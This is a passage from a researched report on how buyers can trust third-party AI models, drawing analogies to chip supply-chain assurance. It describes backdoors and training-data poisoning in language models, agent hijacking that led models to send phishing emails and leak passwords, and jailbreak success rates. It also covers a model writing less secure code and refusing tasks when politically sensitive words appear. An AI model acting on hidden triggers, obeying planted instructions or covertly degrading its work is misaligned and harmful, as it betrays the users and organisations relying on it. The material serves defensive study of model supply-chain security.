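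US policy has since moved towards other solutions. By July 2022, the defence department relied on what it called quantifiable assurance, which means gathering evidence from commercial companies' own design and production processes, according to a congressional report quoted in the U.S. Air Force's *MQA Report*. Intel now offers its advanced 18A process to the US government as a trusted domestic source. A government that can get its most advanced chips made at home has less reason to combine a foreign foundry with an older domestic one. Split manufacturing therefore still appears to be a research technique, not a service that ordinary chip buyers can order.

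### Is there an equivalent for models?

The closest common practice in AI is partial outsourcing, in which a user retrains a downloaded model on private data. As in split manufacturing, the supplier makes the larger and more expensive part without seeing how the customer will finish it. But unlike a chip that can't function until the trusted foundry adds the remaining wires, a downloaded model already works, so its supplier can plant and test a backdoor that may survive the user's retraining.

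Federated learning divides the training data instead. To keep their data private, several organisations train a shared model, each on its own data, and exchange only the changes to the weights. Federated learning doesn't prevent backdoors by itself, and it can increase the risk of them because any participant can contribute changes that plant one.

Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 proposal addresses backdoors by having the supplier prove that it followed an agreed training procedure. The buyer makes the decisions and the supplier only carries them out, much as a foundry carries out a design house's instructions. However, the proposal relies on proofs that require a lot of computation instead of on secrecy.

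Split manufacturing protects a trusted designer from an untrusted manufacturer by hiding part of the design. Someone who downloads a finished model can't protect themselves this way, because the supplier both designed and made the model.

Attackers can divide their work too. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) showed that a backdoor split between a model and the chip that runs it can evade leading defences that examine only the model.

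## Relying on the supplier: accredited foundries, training records and purchasing rules

Split manufacturing would let a buyer use a foundry it does not trust. Most buyers instead look for a supplier they have reason to trust, or ask for evidence of how the supplier made the product.

### The Trusted Foundry programme

In 2003 Paul Wolfowitz, then US deputy defence secretary, called for a strategy to secure trusted chips for weapons, intelligence and communications. According to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025), the Defense Department and the National Security Agency set up the Trusted Foundry programme in 2004, and the department eventually signed a ten-year contract with IBM.

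A year later, the Defense Science Board, which advises the department, published *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005), the report to which Paar traced the start of hardware Trojan research. The board warned that chip production was moving abroad, and it did not think that electrical tests or taking chips apart could reliably reveal tampering. It also concluded that the department had "no overall vision of its future microelectronics components needs", a finding that Congress's audit office, the GAO, repeated in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015).

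To accredit a supplier, the department assesses the integrity of the people and processes that design, make and distribute its chips. The supplier must obtain security clearances for its buildings and staff. By August 2014, 64 suppliers had passed. Accreditation makes an attack harder, but it assesses the company rather than testing its chips. A cleared employee with access to the layout files could still alter them.

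The programme limited the department's choice of chips. GAO found that only IBM, of the 64 suppliers, had leading-edge technology that met the department's needs. Advanced factories cost billions of dollars a year to run and depend on huge orders for consumer electronics, while the military buys small numbers of unusual chips and has little influence on the market. Future access became uncertain when IBM transferred its factories to the foreign-owned GlobalFoundries in July 2015. *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* (Merritt, 2017) reported that the government was working with a single factory, which made nothing finer than 32 nanometres, when some phones already contained 10-nanometre chips. *Trusted State-of-the-Art Foundry Access* (Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, 2018) put the department at "very high risk" of losing even this source and found no plan for replacing it.

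Commercial chipmakers had little reason to seek accreditation. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that advises the government, observed in 2017 that their international workforces made the requirements hard to meet. The department also made most of its purchases outside the trusted supply chain, and most of the chips it bought were ordinary commercial products, according to Aviation Today's *Mitigating Risks in the Commercial Microelectronics Supply Chain* (2023).

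The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) concluded that the United States was now clearly behind in leading-edge manufacturing, and that the Defense Department would have to work with international firms as well as Intel. These are the main reasons for the move towards quantifiable assurance, which relies on commercial companies' own evidence.

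The older programme is still running. GlobalFoundries holds a ten-year contract worth $3.1 billion, the third of its kind, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract*. That contract dates from 2023, so in 2026 the department has accredited factories for some chips and relies on evidence from commercial suppliers for others. The product still needs to be checked under either approach. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies (2024) pointed out that making a chip in America does not by itself keep it free of malware.

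### What a model's supplier can disclose

No government accredits AI developers in this way, so the user of a third-party model has to ask how the developer made it. The developer can answer most simply with an AI bill of materials, which lists the base model, datasets, software libraries and licences, often with a hash for each file. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for software bills of materials, also cover models and datasets. Such a list takes little work to produce and can describe a model of any size, but it contains only what the supplier chose to declare. A signature on the list, like one on a model file, proves who signed it but doesn't prove that the contents are true.

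Many declarations are also vague. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, says it trained the base version of V3 only on plain web pages and e-books. DeepSeek adds that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This is informative, but nobody could use it to check whether a particular document was in the data. The model card for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, in NVIDIA's *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking*, lists the data collection method as "Undisclosed".

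A few developers publish everything. For the Pythia models, the research group EleutherAI released the code, the training data in the exact order used, and many checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Apertus, a Swiss model from 2025 with 70 billion weights, is one of the largest whose developers have released their data and code. An outsider can search such data for anything suspicious and could in principle repeat the training. But a full repeat costs as much as the original, and it would not produce exactly the same weights because of small differences in how hardware rounds numbers.

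### Checking a training record

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for a check that takes less computation. The developer gives an auditor the training data, the code and a series of checkpoints, and the auditor tests whether that data and code produced the checkpoints.

To begin with, the developer can't choose the starting weights or the order of the data. A random-number generator produces both from a seed, and the seed is a hash of the whole dataset:

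seed = *H*(*H*(*d*<sub>1</sub>), *H*(*d*<sub>2</sub>), …, *H*(*d*<sub>*a*</sub>), *r*)

Here *H* is a hash function, *d*<sub>1</sub> to *d*<sub>*a*</sub> are the documents and *r* is a short number that the developer picks. Changing one letter in one document gives a different seed and so a completely different order. After training a model, a developer can't easily invent another dataset that would have led to the same weights.

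The auditor then uses the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. For a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the measure is

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on text kept out of training − loss on *d*

where the loss is how improbable the model finds a text. Suppose the loss on unseen text is 3.30 at two successive checkpoints, while the loss on a certain document falls from 3.30 to 3.20. *M* then rises from 0 to 0.10, which suggests that the model read the document between the two checkpoints. If the developer invented a checkpoint, this rise is missing.

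Where something looks odd, the auditor repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next and calculates

error = distance between the repeated and reported weights ÷ average distance that each moved

If both moved by 10 and ended 0.5 apart, the error is 5%. The auditor has to allow some error because of rounding differences.

Choi and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and on Pythia models with up to a billion. They could tell when a developer had joined two training runs, made up intermediate checkpoints or skipped as little as 5% of the data in a segment. The new tests added 1.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting any repeated segments.

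These checks provide statistical evidence, not proof, and the auditor has to see the developer's confidential data. They don't apply to reinforcement learning, a common later stage of training, because its data do not exist in advance. Choi and colleagues say that their method cannot detect small additions to the data or small edits to the weights, so it cannot yet "spot inserted backdoors".

### Proofs that keep the data secret

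A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show a checker that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the numbers in it. A developer could publish commitments, which fix its data and weights without disclosing them, and then prove that the agreed training procedure produces those weights from that data. Goldwasser and colleagues had this kind of proof in mind for suppliers in 2022.

The obstacle is how much computation the proofs need. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier systems. The first practical one, from 2023, handled a simple statistical model with about 1,000 weights. Kaizen, from 2024, handles an image classifier with 10.1 million weights. It needs 882 seconds to prove a single training step, although a checker can verify the result in a fraction of a second. Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run had 18,000 steps. At Kaizen's speed, proving 18,000 steps would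 take about six months, even for a network with a twelfth of GPT-2's weights. *zkDL* (2023) reports a much faster system that takes under a second per step, but its network is about the same size as Kaizen's and still far smaller than a language model.

Proving only part of the training history takes less computation. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes proofs for every step of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. These proofs do not cover the base model's training. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZKAudit, which lets an auditor ask further questions about committed data later. For example, an auditor could ask whether a newly discovered poisoned document was in the training set.

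Liang and colleagues gave up on proving how a model was trained, and their method proves a test result instead. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test texts, and the developer proves what the model scored on them. Because the weights are fixed first, the developer can't tune the model to the test. For a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, they estimate 131 seconds per proof, after about half an hour to commit to the weights. They calculated this from measurements of the separate operations, not from a complete proof. Although the method's name stands for proof of training, it does not show which data the developer used.

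| Evidence | What it can establish | Cost | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI bill of materials | What the supplier declared | Very little | No limit |
| Published data and code | Whether the same training gives a similar model | As much as the original training | 70 billion weights (Apertus) |
| Choi and colleagues' tests | Whether the reported data broadly match the checkpoints | 1.3% of training, plus any repeated segments | 1 billion |
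| Zero-knowledge proof of every training step (Kaizen) | That the committed data and procedure gave these weights | About 15 minutes per step | 10 million |
| Liang and colleagues' proof | What score the committed weights achieved | 131 seconds per text, plus the commitment | 13 billion (estimate) |

### A true record of poisoned data

Even a perfect proof would show only that certain data produced certain weights. The data may still contain a backdoor the developer doesn't know about, because developers collect much of their text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

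Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The backdoor made a model write gibberish when its input contained the trigger. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

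For the largest model, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of 260 billion tokens. If documents averaged 1,000 tokens, there would be about 260 million of them, and an auditor who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one. A targeted search would do much better at finding gibberish, which is easy to recognise, but it might not do much better with subtler material. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learned a planted response that never appeared in its training data.

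The gibberish backdoor is simple, and more complicated behaviour may need more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. When the researchers instead poisoned the fine-tuning of an existing model, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

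A training record is still useful. Egler and colleagues' auditing agents found almost nothing without the training data and much more with it. And if somebody later identifies a poisoned dataset, users can look up which models it went into in a bill of materials.

### What official evaluations measure

The best-known government tests of third-party models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that compared three DeepSeek models with four US models on 19 benchmarks. The US models did better on almost every benchmark, and the gap was largest in software engineering and hacking tasks.

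CAISI also tested how well the models resisted agent hijacking and jailbreaking. In agent hijacking, someone places malicious instructions where an AI agent will read them, such as in an email. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model followed these instructions 12 times as often as agents based on the leading US models, and in the simulation they sent phishing emails and passed on passwords. In jailbreaking, a user words a request to get around a model's refusals. With a common technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models.

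These weaknesses are serious for a buyer, but they are not backdoors. An attacker exploits them from outside, and CAISI did not suggest that DeepSeek had planted them. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which led to the evaluation, also asked for an assessment of possible backdoors in foreign models, but CAISI did not mention any search for hidden triggers in its published findings.

The later evaluations don't either. In November 2025, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking for ability, adoption and censorship. The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese and 7% when they were in English. The language of a question changed the model's behaviour much as a trigger would, but the testers found this only because they thought to vary it. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) reported ability and cost, and put the model about eight months behind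 the US frontier.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) again examined security. The testers downloaded the Chinese model's weights and ran them on their own servers, so the results apply to that file and not necessarily to the developer's online service. None of the public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, but it resisted attacks tailored to it less well than the US models did. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused to help develop working exploits when the task did not sound malicious. The tests covered ability, hijacking and safeguards, and CAISI's later, preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3 covered hacking ability. A good result in any of these evaluations is therefore no evidence that a model lacks a backdoor.

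### Politically sensitive words and insecure code

The security company CrowdStrike came closer to looking for triggers. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes giving 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1 and adding details that should not have affected the code, such as who the customer was. The researchers tried 121 combinations of these details and collected five answers for each task with each combination, or 30,250 in all. Another language model graded the answers. It identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of a sample of 85 answers that a person had also graded.

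When the prompts contained no sensitive words, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. This rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after its reasoning contained a plan for a full answer. The researchers ran the published weights without any outside filter, so the refusals came from the model itself.

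The Tibet figure comes from only 250 answers. If the baseline had the same number, chance could produce a gap that large in a few of the 120 comparisons. The stronger evidence is that the significant results cluster around subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive.

CrowdStrike does not claim to know the cause, but thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things. That association may then have spread to unrelated tasks, an effect that researchers have seen elsewhere and call emergent misalignment. If so, the weakness would be a natural Trojan, meaning one that nobody planted. The customer gets worse code whether or not anyone planted the weakness, and CrowdStrike advises companies to test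 a model in the setting where they will use it.

### Purchasing rules

Many early restrictions concerned DeepSeek's app and online service. In February 2025 Australia ordered government agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and devices. Texas and New York banned the app from state government devices that winter. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) alleges that the app sends users' data to China. An organisation that runs the open weights on its own computers avoids that risk, but the weights could still contain a backdoor.

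US defence rules also cover AI models. Under the annual defence act that became law in December 2025, the Defense Department must remove AI developed by DeepSeek, or by the hedge fund behind it, from its systems. The act also bars contractors from using such AI in defence work, with exceptions for purposes such as research and testing. In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House asked civilian agencies to use AI developed and produced in the United States as much as possible, but it did not ban foreign models.

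Under the European Union's AI Act, developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU must publish a summary of their training data, wherever they are based. None of these rules requires a search for hidden triggers before a model is purchased.

### Judging a model by its origin

One reason to consider a model's origin is that no test can rule out a backdoor, so a buyer has to ask who had the opportunity and the motive to plant one. A government can pressure a company under its jurisdiction, and a buyer abroad may have no legal remedy. The House committee argues that DeepSeek's model covertly censors and manipulates information as Chinese law requires.

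A model's origin can also change how much a buyer should trust an alarm. If one in twenty models from a certain group of suppliers were malicious, instead of one in a thousand, about 75% of the alarms from Egler and colleagues' agent would be correct, instead of about 5%. But nobody has measured how common malicious models are in any country, so a buyer would have to guess these rates.

Opponents can point out that models from one country differ widely. CAISI's hijacking tests found severe weaknesses in DeepSeek's models in 2025, while GLM-5.2 withstood every public attack in 2026. Uren (2025) compares DeepSeek with an American model in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* and notes that political bias is not confined to Chinese models. A domestic developer that trains on the public web can also pick up 250 poisoned documents as easily as a foreign one.

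A model's origin can also be hard to determine. CrowdStrike tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama, an American model, on answers from DeepSeek-R1. This model often showed even stronger biases than R1. Conversely, an American or European product may have a Chinese base. According to the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, Alibaba's Qwen models were the starting point for 39% of the fine-tuned models created on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025. A buyer who wants to apply a rule about origin therefore needs a reliable record of each model's ancestry, not just the seller's name.
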